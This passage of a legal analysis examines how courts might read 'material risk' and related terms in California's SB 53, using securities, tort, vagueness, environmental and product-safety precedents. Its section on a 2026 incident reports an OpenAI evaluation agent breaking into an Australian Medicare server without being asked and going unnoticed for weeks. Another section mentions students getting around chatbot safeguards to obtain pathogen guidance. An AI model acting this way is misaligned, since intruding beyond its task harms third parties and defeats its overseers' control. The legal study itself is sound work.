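Courts must weigh the probability of a merger against its magnitude. Board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations are evidence of probability. The size of the companies and the likely premium over the market price are evidence of magnitude. The U.S. Supreme Court said its approach was consistent with a case in which talks were material even though the merger was not yet probable. It also quoted an advisory committee's view that materiality cannot be translated into a numerical formula. It did not decide how the test applies to other uncertain information, such as earnings forecasts.

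In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, the legal scholar Stephen J. Choi (2008) points out two problems with the Court's test. The test multiplies probability by magnitude, but the justices did not say whether the result has to reach $1 million, $10 million or some other amount. And jurors who know that an event happened may overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. The second problem would also affect "foreseeable," since a jury would probably consider that word only after something had gone wrong.

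The securities-law meaning of "material" suits some parts of SB 53. When the act prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, a court can ask how a reasonable reader would have understood the statement, as it would with a statement to investors. That meaning is harder to apply to "material risk." In securities law, a fact is material to an investor deciding whether to buy, sell or vote, but SB 53 doesn't specify who a risk must be material to. An emergency official might want to know about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a nerve gas attack that a customer choosing a chatbot would ignore.

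Judges can also tell from board minutes and bankers' letters whether merger talks are serious. There are no established signs that an AI catastrophe is becoming more likely. A court could settle on some, such as repeated test results or a real attack that failed, but a developer would not know them in advance.

### Whether "material" must refer to probability

The size of a risk depends on the harm's severity and likelihood. SB 53 sets the required severity with thresholds for casualties and damage, so "material" seems to refer mainly to likelihood. The statute gives no probability.

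The numbers set only a minimum, so "material" could still refer partly to severity. An attack that killed 60 people and one that killed six million would both exceed the minimum, but under *Basic* the risk of the second could be material at a much lower probability. This matters for the very largest disasters, but it does not help a developer worried about an attack that might kill 60 people. The Legislature has already decided that such an attack is severe enough, so the only open question is whether it is probable enough.

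"Material" might instead refer to how much danger a model adds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the definition partly in these terms, quoting advice from the governor's working group to concentrate on "marginal risk," meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. But other parts of the definition already cover added risk. One excludes risk from information people can find elsewhere, and another requires the developer's work to "materially contribute" to the harm. If "material risk" also meant added risk, the definition would cover the same idea three times and not address probability.

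The argument therefore mostly holds. It also explains why "material" is harder to apply here than elsewhere in the act. A developer can judge whether a change to its framework is a "material modification" by comparing the old document with the new one, but it has no similar comparison for judging whether a risk is a "material risk."

### Risk

Even a percentage would be incomplete without a time period, and SB 53 does not specify one. A 1 in 100 chance per year is about 1 in 400 over three months and nearly 1 in 10 over ten years. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights, people can keep using copies indefinitely.

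The definition also leaves unclear whether a developer should judge each of its models separately, though the phrase "a frontier model" suggests that it should. If a court set the threshold at an annual risk of 1 in 100, five models with a risk of 1 in 500 each would all fall below it, even though their combined risk would be about 1 in 100.

Safeguards can change the figure much more. A model might readily explain how to make a nerve agent when its developer tests it without filters, but almost never do so for the public. The California Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Ghilotti*. California can detain some sex offenders after their prison terms if they are likely to commit new sexual violence "without appropriate treatment and custody." The state argued that experts evaluating an offender had to ignore the chance that he would seek treatment voluntarily. The court disagreed,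 because an offender who would be safe with voluntary treatment after release might not need custody.

By the same reasoning, a developer could take into account the safeguards it will keep in place. The text of SB 53 supports this, since it refers to the risk from what the developer does with the model. But it also covers risk from "storage," and the filters on a company's chatbot are useless once a thief has copied the weights, so a developer would also have to estimate the chance of theft.

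### Materially contribute

In California, a defendant is usually responsible for harm only if its conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing it. Under the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), conduct meets this test if reasonable people would say that it helped bring the harm about. A "remote or trivial" connection is not enough, but the conduct need not be the only cause. Under the council's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person's conduct was also a substantial factor.

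These instructions are a useful guide to "materially contribute." A model's help would still count even though a terrorist made the decision to attack. Otherwise, the definition's clause on weapons would cover almost nothing, because people would be the ones using them. The model's contribution would also still count if another company had taken the published model and removed its safeguards. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, business groups asked for a statement that developers are not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The definition contains no such exception.

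Another part of the tort test is less suitable. Under an optional sentence in Instruction 430, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. If an attacker used one company's model but could have got identical help from a competitor's, the first company would not count as contributing, and the competitor could make the same argument if the attacker had chosen its model. SB 53 seems to reject this reasoning. It excludes information that people can find elsewhere, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model," so a developer cannot rely on the exclusion just because a competitor's model provides the same information.

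The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025) offers a closer parallel. Many people with these cancers worked around several companies' products and cannot prove whose fibres made them ill. The instruction lets them rely on an expert's testimony that, to a reasonable medical probability, exposure to one company's product was a substantial factor contributing to their risk of cancer. A court could similarly ask how much a model adds to the chance of an attack. But the asbestos expert is explaining an existing illness and can draw on long medical experience, while a developer has to estimate its model's contribution to an attack that may not have been planned yet.

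The definition also depends on both the probability that a model contributes to harm and the size of its contribution, but it has no rule for weighing one against the other. A model might have a 1 in 100 chance of giving an attacker slight help and a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving decisive help. Neither possibility clearly meets the definition, since the slight help may be too small a contribution and the decisive help may be too improbable.

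### "Likely" and "more likely than not"

A risk that a developer's work "will" contribute to harm need not be a risk that is more likely than not to materialize. The word "risk" leaves the probability open, just as a forecaster can give a 10 percent chance that it will rain. A developer might still argue that a risk is material only if the harm is more likely than not, and the definition's wording offers some support, because it says "will" where many laws would say "could."

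California's courts have rejected a better-than-50-percent test even for the stronger word "likely." In *Ghilotti*, the California Supreme Court quoted a legal dictionary that called the word "a strong 'possible' but a weak 'probable,'" and listed statutes in which the Legislature had written "more likely than not" when it meant that. The court concluded that an offender was "likely" to commit new crimes if he presented "a serious and well-founded risk" of doing so, which required much more than a mere possibility but not a better-than-even chance. It gave the word the same meaning at trial in *People v. Roberge*. The California Court of Appeal looked to *Ghilotti* when interpreting the word, which it called "troublesome," in *People v. Wilson*, a child endangerment case.

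A better-than-even test is even less plausible for "material risk," since people ordinarily talk about the risk of things they do not expect to happen, such as a house fire. The Legislature could require better-than-even odds when it wanted to, as it did elsewhere in SB 53 by making an employee who claims retaliation prove the connection by a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not.

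"Materially likely" would probably require a higher chance than "material risk," because the harm would have to be likely in some sense, and *Ghilotti* excludes mere possibilities. But nobody could reliably quantify the difference. The *Ghilotti* court defined "likely" by describing a kind of risk, so the two phrases are close in meaning. It also stressed the public danger from violent offenders and the difficulty of predicting what people will do. A court interpreting a law that mostly requires documents from companies might accept a much smaller chance.

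*Ghilotti* also rejected the argument that due process requires a better than even chance before the state can detain someone. That ruling concerned how dangerous the person must be, not whether the law gave fair notice, so it helps California only indirectly. The California Court of Appeal's decision in *People v. Berg* (2016) is more relevant. It concerned a sentencing law that used the phrase "unreasonable risk of danger to public safety." The court agreed with an earlier ruling that the phrase was clear enough because the law gave examples of the evidence a trial court could consider. SB 53 lists harms and types of model behaviour, but not evidence that would show how probable they are.

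### One model under three readings

Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups a year try to use a model to commit mass murder, and that the developer's evaluations suggest the model's help raises each group's chance of success by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The yearly chance that the model contributes to a mass-casualty attack is then about ten times as high, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Suppose also that a court would value the harm from such an attack at $1 billion.

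| Reading of "material" | Illustrative cut-off | At 1 in 10,000 a year | At 1 in 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Above 1 in 2 | Not material | Not material |
| Probability weighed against magnitude | Expected harm of $1 million a year | Not material ($100,000) | Material ($10 million) |
| More than negligible | Above 1 in 1 million | Material | Material |

If "material" means more likely than not, the developer's risk is clearly not material, because even the highest estimate is far below one half. A model with a yearly risk of 1 in 100 would have to stay in use for 69 years before the chance of an attack passed one half. But under this reading, a company could believe that its model had a one in three chance of causing mass death and still call the risk immaterial. Few judges would accept a reading in which the act's central term applied to so few risks.

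Weighing probability against magnitude has the best support in precedent but helps this developer least. The expected harm is between $100,000 and $10 million a year. If the cut-off is $10 million, one of the amounts Choi mentions, only the very top of the range reaches it. If it is $1 million, every probability estimate of 1 in 1,000 or higher does. The developer doesn't know which cut-off applies or where in the range the true expected harm falls.

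Taking the middle of the range would not solve the problem, because statisticians could defend two different midpoints. The ordinary average of the two ends is about 1 in 200, which gives an expected harm of $5 million. The midpoint on a scale of powers of ten is 1 in 1,000, which gives $1 million.

This reading lets the state act on remote dangers if they are large enough. For an engineered disease that would cause $100 billion in harm, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would be enough to reach the $10 million cut-off.

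If "material" means more than negligible, the answer is again clear. The developer's whole range is above one in a million, so it should treat the risk as catastrophic and say so in its reports. But most capable models might then qualify, and the state could receive the kind of avalanche of information that worried the justices in *TSC*. "Negligible" also has no fixed value, so a developer whose estimates ran from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 still might not know whether its risk was material.

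There is a good case for a low bar in a disclosure law. In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that doubts about whether information is important should be resolved in favour of the people the disclosure rule protects. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted an international report's warning that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in what AI can do. The report also warned that early measures might prove unnecessary, but an unnecessary summary costs a large developer little. In *Ethyl* and *Benzene*, federal judges had to decide how small a chance of harm could justify much more expensive duties.

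### What capability evaluations can prove

Better testing could only partly narrow the developer's range. A capability evaluation helps to show how much a model would assist an attacker, but not how many people will try to attack, which depends on politics, policing and chance. If the example had 100 groups instead of ten, every estimate would be ten times higher, even with the same model and test results.

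Evaluations are also better at showing that an ability exists than that it does not. If an agent breaks into a practice network once, its developer knows that it can. But if the agent runs 300 times on tasks that might tempt it to attack another computer and never does, the true attack rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, at 95 percent confidence under standard statistical assumptions. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without an attack. Even then, if customers run the model a million times a day, the result does not rule out 100 attacks a day. These estimates also assume that the test tasks resemble what customers will ask for.

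A test may also measure less than the legal question requires. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got around chatbots' safeguards. Within an hour, they had identified four potential pandemic pathogens, and the chatbots had explained how to make them and which DNA suppliers might not screen orders. The exercise is good evidence that the danger was foreseeable, but it does not show whether the students could have made any of the pathogens, which is much harder than reading instructions. The committee's account also did not compare them with students who had only a search engine, so we cannot tell how much the chatbots contributed.

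Evaluations could still help a prosecutor. If a developer's own tests showed its model guiding beginners through most of the work of making a weapon, the developer would have trouble claiming that the risk was unforeseeable or that the model's help was trivial. But the tests would not establish the probability of an attack, and experts might reasonably disagree about it by a factor of 100.

### Abilities discovered after release

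Suppose the invented company from earlier releases its model, and three weeks later a customer finds that it can break into hospital networks without human guidance. The risk existed on release day. Whether it was foreseeable that day depends on what the company should have concluded from the engineer's first observation and whether it should have delayed the release to run a proper test. If an attack followed, a jury would find it hard to ignore the attack when judging what was foreseeable.

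Once the customer makes the discovery, the risk is plainly foreseeable, but the developer takes on few new duties. SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to correct its transparency report when someone learns more about a model already in use. The discovery is not itself a critical safety incident, because nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived its developer. The company's own framework might require a new assessment. Otherwise, the discovery mainly affects what the company can say about the risk. On release day it could have claimed in good faith that the risk was low, but repeating that claim a month later would be much harder to defend.

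### Publicly available help

The exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available in a "substantially similar form." Suppose a model writes a single clear set of instructions from facts scattered across 40 scientific papers. Every fact is public, but the instructions may not exist anywhere else. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seems to have had this in mind when it contrasted a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a model that can combine the information and guide a user through making one. On that view, the exclusion would not cover the model's help. A developer could reply that a patient reader might do the same work in a week, and the statute does not specify how much effort makes two forms different.

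Oddly, the exclusion may also cover information that came from a foundation model. If a user posts instructions the model wrote on a website, anyone can find them there without using a model, and the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model. A court would probably refuse to let a developer escape the definition because a user had published its model's output, but it would have to go beyond the literal words to do so.

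### Many small harms with one cause

Suppose a fault in a shopping agent leads copies of it to steal an average of $500 each from three million customers over six weeks. The thefts total $1.5 billion and share one cause, but they probably don't meet the single-incident requirement, especially since lawmakers removed the draft's references to a scheme and a course of conduct, which would have easily covered them.

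If the same agents emptied all the accounts in one hour after a faulty update, a court could more easily call the thefts a single incident, even though the customers would lose the same amount for the same reason. A developer can therefore find out that its agents are prone to theft and still not know whether the risk is catastrophic under the statute, because that depends on how quickly the thefts would happen.

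### An intrusion that did little damage

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending during an internal capability evaluation, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from another government body, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read some of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

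OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. The company emailed the Australian government on September 10. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* (2026) reported that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts." Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

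If the agent ran on a frontier model, its behaviour looks like the kind SB 53 describes. It carried out an intrusion that nobody had asked for, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed for nearly eight weeks. Yet the law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the breach to California. The breach injured no one and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so no catastrophic risk had materialised. Reports also do not suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring. If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, the 15-day reporting deadline would have passed on August 27 at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia.

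The breach is more important as evidence about future risk. By mid-August, OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked outside computers in both June and July, the second time at Hugging Face, so it could hardly call a more serious intrusion unforeseeable. It is much less clear whether the risk was also material. The Medicare site held statistics, and an agent that can break into it may be far from able to shut down a hospital system. But real intrusions provide evidence of how often agents misbehave, which tests on a practice network cannot. OpenAI should probably have treated the risk from its internal agents as catastrophic if "material" means more than negligible, but could have ignored it if "material" means more likely than not. If probability must be weighed against magnitude, reasonable lawyers could advise the company differently.

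The breach also shows how much "foreseeable" depends on whether developers check their records. OpenAI had the evidence in its records from June but did not find it until August. If a worse attack had happened in July, the company could truthfully have said it did not know, and a court would have had to decide how quickly a reasonable developer reviews the records of billions of runs.

### What commentators and officials want defined

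Most public discussion of unclear terms in SB 53 is about whom the law covers. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Justin Curl (2025) focuses on "frontier model." He asks what happens when a company fine-tunes an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. The computing threshold includes the original training, but the company may be unable to find out how much computing that took, as with Alibaba's Qwen models, for which Alibaba did not disclose the figure. Counting the total could make Airbnb a frontier developer for adapting Qwen to customer service, while leaving out the original training could let companies that build products on powerful open models escape the law. Curl would count the total but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business.

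He raises a similar problem about distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model can be nearly as capable while using far less computing. He suggests that the Department of Technology may need to count the larger model's computing toward the smaller model's total, though the department can only recommend that change to the Legislature.

Curl's advice on other California laws would also apply to "foreseeable" and "material," though he does not discuss those terms. One of those laws requires chatbot companies to take "reasonable measures" against sexual content in conversations with minors. He warns that companies may treat common industry practice as enough, and he wants officials to publish acceptable error rates and explain how well safeguards should resist attempts to get around them. Without early guidance, he expects companies to guess,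 courts to disagree and clarity to take years. Officials would find it harder to publish an acceptable probability of catastrophe, because they could not check it against experience as they can a chatbot's error rate.

In its official review, the Department of Technology must consider how complicated it is to determine whether the law covers a person or a model, and whether outsiders can verify the answer, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). "Material risk" would do badly on both criteria. Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much computing went into a model, but they cannot check a developer's private judgment that a danger is too remote to matter.

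Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the act as vague on five of ten principles, mainly because it lacks requirements such as independent audits and a ban on dangerous releases, rather than because its wording is unclear. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* takes a more favourable view and calls the catastrophic risk standard a "duty of care" that courts can evaluate. But the act contains no general duty of care, so a court would be evaluating whether a company reported a risk properly.

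Even well-informed readers have changed the definition when restating it. Goodwin refers to a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's use of a model "could" cause the harm. Brookings omits both adjectives and refers to outcomes that "could lead to" the deaths or damage. A guide for developers by Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab omits "material" and lists expert help with weapons as an alternative to mass casualties, although the statute requires both. In a letter supporting the bill, Anthropic, which has to comply with the law, described it as covering risks that "could foreseeably and materially contribute" to mass casualties. Summaries for general readers are weak evidence that lawyers cannot follow the text, but a developer relying on *Connally* would point out that all four replaced "will" with "could."

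## Laws that turn on how much risk is too much

Both sides in a dispute over "material risk" could rely on *Johnson v. United States* (2015). In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law because judges could not tell how to estimate a risk or how much risk was enough. The Court also wrote that laws with similar wording are generally sound when they apply to something a person actually did. SB 53's prospects depend partly on whether a forecast about an AI model is more like the risk estimate in *Johnson* or a judgment about actual conduct.

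### The sentencing law in *Johnson*

Under the Armed Career Criminal Act, a felon caught with a gun faced at least 15 years in prison, instead of at most 10, if he had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" or a serious drug offence. Violent felonies included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another."

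Samuel Johnson told undercover agents that he planned to attack a Mexican consulate, and showed them an AK-47 and more than 1,000 rounds of ammunition. He pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon. Whether he got a longer sentence depended on an old conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

Under a method called the categorical approach, the judges had to look at how the law defined Johnson's earlier crime and ignore what he had done with the shotgun. They therefore had to picture the "ordinary case" of possessing such a gun, estimate the risk of injury in that case, and decide whether the risk was serious.

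Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the Court's opinion, found that judges had no reliable way to identify the ordinary case. The justices had disagreed about attempted burglary in 2007, and nothing in the law favoured either side's account. Most of them reasoned that a guard or a homeowner might confront the burglar and that violence might follow. Scalia pictured a homeowner who shouts "Who's there?" from the window and a burglar who runs away.

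Judges also did not know how much risk counted as serious. They were supposed to compare each crime with the four that the law named, but the danger of those four varies too. A burglar may enter an occupied house at night or an empty one during the day. An extortionist may threaten violence in person or threaten by mail to reveal an embarrassing secret.

Scalia wrote that each uncertainty might be tolerable in isolation, but that together they left judges guessing. He also cited the Court's four decisions since 2007, in which the justices had compared a crime with its closest relative on the list, consulted statistics, appealed to common sense, and asked whether the crime was typically "purposeful, violent, and aggressive." Lower courts could not agree on what to consider. Some judged the risk of a conspiracy only by the act of agreeing, while others included the chance that the conspirators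 would carry out their plan.

The Court rejected vagueness objections to the same clause in 2007 and 2011 before it changed its mind. An early ruling in favour of SB 53 might not be final either. If California judges kept inventing new tests for "material risk," a later court could treat their failure to settle on one as evidence that the term had no usable meaning.

The government warned that striking down the clause would endanger dozens of laws that use terms such as "substantial risk" and "unreasonable risk." Scalia replied that almost all of those laws concern what a particular defendant did on a particular occasion. He wrote that the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply such a standard "to real-world conduct," and he quoted Holmes's opinions in *Nash* and *International Harvester* to support the distinction.

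### *Dimaya* and *Davis*

*Dimaya* (2018) showed that the confusing list of crimes was not the main problem in *Johnson*. The deportation law in *Dimaya* covered any felony that "by its nature, involves a substantial risk" that the offender would use physical force while committing it. The clause had no list of examples and ignored injuries that might occur after the crime was over. A majority still found it too vague, because judges had to imagine an ordinary case of the crime and then compare its risk with an unstated threshold.

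*United States v. Davis* (2019) involved two men who had robbed a string of gas stations in Texas. Federal law added long sentences for using a gun in a "crime of violence," which it defined in nearly the same words as the deportation law. The government asked the Supreme Court to keep the risk standard but let juries apply it to what a defendant had actually done. Justice Gorsuch, writing for a majority of five, accepted that this would avoid the vagueness problem. But he concluded that the law's text referred to the nature of an offence, not to one defendant's conduct, and that the Court could not rewrite it.

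*Davis* probably helps California more than it hurts. SB 53's definition already refers to what a developer does with its model, so a court could consider the facts about a particular company without rewriting the act.

### Forecasts and real conduct

A developer could still argue that forecasting a catastrophe is speculation. To estimate the risk from the invented company's hacking model, a judge would have to imagine who will misuse it, which hospitals they will attack, how good the hospitals' defences are, and whether anyone will notice in time. In *Johnson*, Scalia similarly objected that judges had to imagine how an ordinary crime "subsequently plays out" as well as how the criminal behaves. A judge applying SB 53 would then have to compare the speculative estimate with a threshold that the law does not state.

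The Court also could not tell whether the risk of possessing a shotgun covered only accidents or included later use in a crime. Thomas (2015), in *Johnson v. United States*, would have ruled for Johnson because the gun threatened nobody until someone chose to use it. Many of the AI harms SB 53 covers also depend on a later choice, by a terrorist or a hacker, but its clause on expert help with weapons makes it clearer than the sentencing law did that such harms can count.

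The state could reply that the model is real, and that a judge can examine its weights, test results, safeguards and release plan. Further tests could reveal more about it, whereas no evidence could have shown whether the "ordinary" burglar gets chased. And any judgment about risk involves imagining events that may never happen. A jury deciding whether someone drove recklessly past a school has to consider the children who might have stepped into the road. If that made a law vague, most of the laws Scalia said he did not doubt would be vague too.

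The state has the better argument, but it could lose that advantage by relying on evidence about models in general. Suppose the company had run few tests, and the state's expert testified that models trained with this much computing power can typically break into hospital networks. The judge would then be assessing a typical model, which is uncomfortably close to assessing the ordinary burglary. Testimony about the company's own model and safeguards would avoid that problem.

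*Johnson* does not settle a harder case, in which experts disagree widely about the risk of a real model and the statute sets no limit. Scalia's reassurance about laws that judge real-world conduct suggests that the statute would survive a vagueness challenge, but he mostly had in mind laws about dangers that juries already understood.

The forecast argument may also help developers under the First Amendment. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit found that a California law requiring companies to report climate-related financial risks was probably unconstitutional. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the court objected that the law required "predictive, subjective" judgments. The ruling concerned compelled speech, so it does not establish that a duty to forecast is vague.

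### Lead in gasoline

Environmental law has long allowed officials to act on uncertain forecasts. The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) concerned a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare." The EPA had decided that lead from car exhausts posed a significant risk of harm, especially to children in cities, and ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon.

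The agency could not isolate the harm caused by lead from car exhaust, because everyone absorbed some lead from food, some children ate flakes of old paint, and lead in the blood is the same whatever its source. Makers of lead additives said the agency needed proof of actual harm from exhaust alone. One of them, Ethyl Corporation, argued that even if a threat of harm was enough, the harm had to be probable.

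The judges rejected that argument by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that people can be in danger from a hurricane that never reaches them, and that a law against endangerment is meant to prevent harm before it happens. He also declined to require that harm be probable. In his view, danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can be as dangerous as a greater risk of a lesser one.

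Wright relied on an earlier case about a mining company that dumped waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, where nearby towns got their drinking water. Doctors had only an unproven theory that swallowing the fibres caused cancer. The appeals court in that case still found that the waste endangered health, because cancer is so serious. But since the risk was somewhat remote, the court gave the company a reasonable time to stop rather than ordering an immediate stop.

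Wright concluded from this that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional" to the harm. This rule weighs probability against magnitude, as the test in *Basic* does, and neither sets a cut-off.

Wright also set a limit, citing a decision that had let nuclear regulators give minimal attention to the worst kind of reactor accident because it was so improbable. A developer could use that decision to argue that a tiny probability of enormous harm is not always material.

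Two other parts of *Ethyl* would help California. The additive makers argued that the word "will" in the statute required more certainty, much as a developer might argue about "will materially contribute." Wright answered that "will" only confirmed that there had to be a danger and did not require the harm to be likely. Ethyl Corporation also pointed out that plagues and storms were known to cause damage, unlike lead from exhausts. Wright replied that Congress wanted the agency to act before an unprecedented disaster, so the lack of a past disaster did not show there was no danger.

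But *Ethyl* was about how much power an agency had, not whether a company had fair notice. The EPA decided whether lead endangered public health and gave refiners a number they could check by measuring their gasoline. SB 53 leaves developers to decide for themselves whether a risk is material. *Ethyl* is therefore good support for reading "material risk" to include improbable disasters, but weaker support for the claim that a developer can tell which improbable disasters count.

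### Benzene at work

Four years later, the Supreme Court gave an agency less room to act on an uncertain risk. Benzene, an industrial chemical, causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had evidence of deaths at higher exposures but could not construct a dose-response curve showing how many cancers to expect at each level. It assumed that no exposure was safe and chose the lowest limit it thought industry could achieve.

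In the Benzene case (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected OSHA's new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the lead opinion, though no majority joined all of it. He reasoned that a workplace can be safe and still carry some risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without thinking of either as unsafe. Before lowering the limit, OSHA had to find that workers faced a "significant" risk under the existing one. Without that requirement, the agency could impose enormous costs over any suspected cause of cancer, however small the danger, and Stevens thought that giving an agency so much power might be unconstitutional.

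Stevens gave two examples of what he meant by significant. A one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant. But a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapour containing 2 percent benzene. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that the agency did not have to calculate an exact probability.

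The risks in the two examples differ by a factor of a million largely because one is the risk of a single drink and the other is the risk of a habit. Someone who took eight drinks of water a day for 70 years would have about 204,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the total risk would be about 1 in 5,000, or about a fifth of the risk in the gasoline example.

The industry's estimate of the risk from benzene also looks much smaller per year than over a career. An industry witness calculated that exposure under the existing limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is 1 death a year for every 90,000 workers, or a 1 in 2,000 chance of death for someone who spends 45 years in the job. The justices did not decide whether a risk of that size was significant.

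AI developers face a more extreme version of this problem because a single model can have so many conversations. If each conversation carried a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, and the model had a billion conversations a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 63 percent. A company could truthfully call this model extremely safe or extremely dangerous, depending on whether it measured the risk per conversation or per year.

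Stevens's figure of one in a thousand is a poor choice for the probability threshold that SB 53 lacks, because it was the chance that one exposed person would die. If 30,000 workers each faced that chance, about 30 would be expected to die. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a single attack that kills 60 people has an expected toll of 0.06 deaths. The attack might still deserve more attention, because its victims die together and never agreed to the risk, but Stevens was not considering that kind of harm.

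The Benzene case is more useful on what the state would have to prove. Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was more likely than not that benzene posed a significant risk, but this did not require cancer itself to be more likely than not. Similarly, if the Attorney General had to prove a case under SB 53 by a preponderance of the evidence, he would need to persuade the judge that a material risk probably existed, not that a catastrophe was probably coming.

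Stevens also allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and to monitor workers' health and correct its limit later. This leaves an agency considerable room to act without precise figures. But, like the EPA, OSHA had to decide how much risk was too much before employers had to comply.

### Reporting dangerous products

The Consumer Product Safety Act is the closest parallel to SB 53, because it makes companies judge a risk themselves and tell the government about it. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer, distributor or retailer must "immediately inform" the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it learns of certain dangers, including a product that "creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death." The law gives no probability for "unreasonable," just as SB 53 gives none for "material." The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Consumer Product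 Safety Notification Requirements* (2008) told companies that the statute contained no objective standards.

The act makes the duty depend on what a company knows. A company must report once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its product is dangerous, as Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025) explains. It cannot wait for proof, but it does not have to report a danger if none of its information suggests one. The only comparable limit in SB 53's definition is the word "foreseeable," and the definition does not say how much evidence makes a risk foreseeable.

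Companies have had little success arguing that the product safety duty is vague. When the government sued Spectrum Brands for failing to report faulty carafe handles on its coffee makers on time, the company raised vagueness among its defences. A federal judge rejected those defences and found that the company had reported years late. Thomas observed in *Johnson* that vagueness challenges to business regulations have mostly failed since the late 1930s. In one of his examples, the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring drivers who carried dangerous chemicals to avoid crowded places and tunnels "so far as practicable."

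The most serious test so far involved Charley Loh and Simon Chu, the chief executive and chief administrative officer of Gree USA, a California company that sold Chinese-made dehumidifiers. According to the indictment described in Mondaq's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First Ever Criminal Prosecution*, in July 2012 a customer sent them a video of a burning dehumidifier. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Convicted in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution* links the machines eventually recalled to more than 450 reported fires, though the recalls covered many more machines than Gree USA's.

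In November 2023, a jury convicted both men of conspiring to defraud the commission and of failing to report. In June 2025, Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40. The government had asked for up to 10 years and the defence for probation, Courthouse News reported. These were the first prison sentences for executives who failed to report under the act, according to Arnold & Porter's *Benchmark Product Safety Case* (2025). Two affiliated companies agreed to pay $91 million under a deal that let them avoid trial, and Gree USA pleaded guilty and paid a $500,000 fine, according to Jones Day's *Landmark Enforcement Under US CPSA Leads to Sentencing of Corporate Executives* (2025).

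Both men appealed to the Ninth Circuit, Cooley reported. Published accounts of the prosecution mention no ruling on vagueness, and the argument would have been hard to win on these facts. Prosecutors charged the men with a "knowing and willful" failure to report (*United States of America v. Simon Chu and Charley Loh*, U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2019), so they had to prove more than a bad estimate of risk. Few people would also need a definition of "unreasonable" to recognise the danger of an appliance that catches fire.

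Prosecutors still use the law. Royal Sovereign received an $8 million fine in April 2026 after pleading guilty to wilfully failing to report dangerous air conditioners, according to Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026). The fine is eight times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

These cases show that a reporting duty can work without a numerical threshold, even when violators can go to prison. They offer less guidance on a company that honestly cannot tell whether its product is dangerous enough to report, such as the developer whose model has an untested hacking ability. A closer parallel would be a manufacturer that had received no complaints and whose engineers disagreed about whether a part might overheat.

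### What evidence and institutions these laws had

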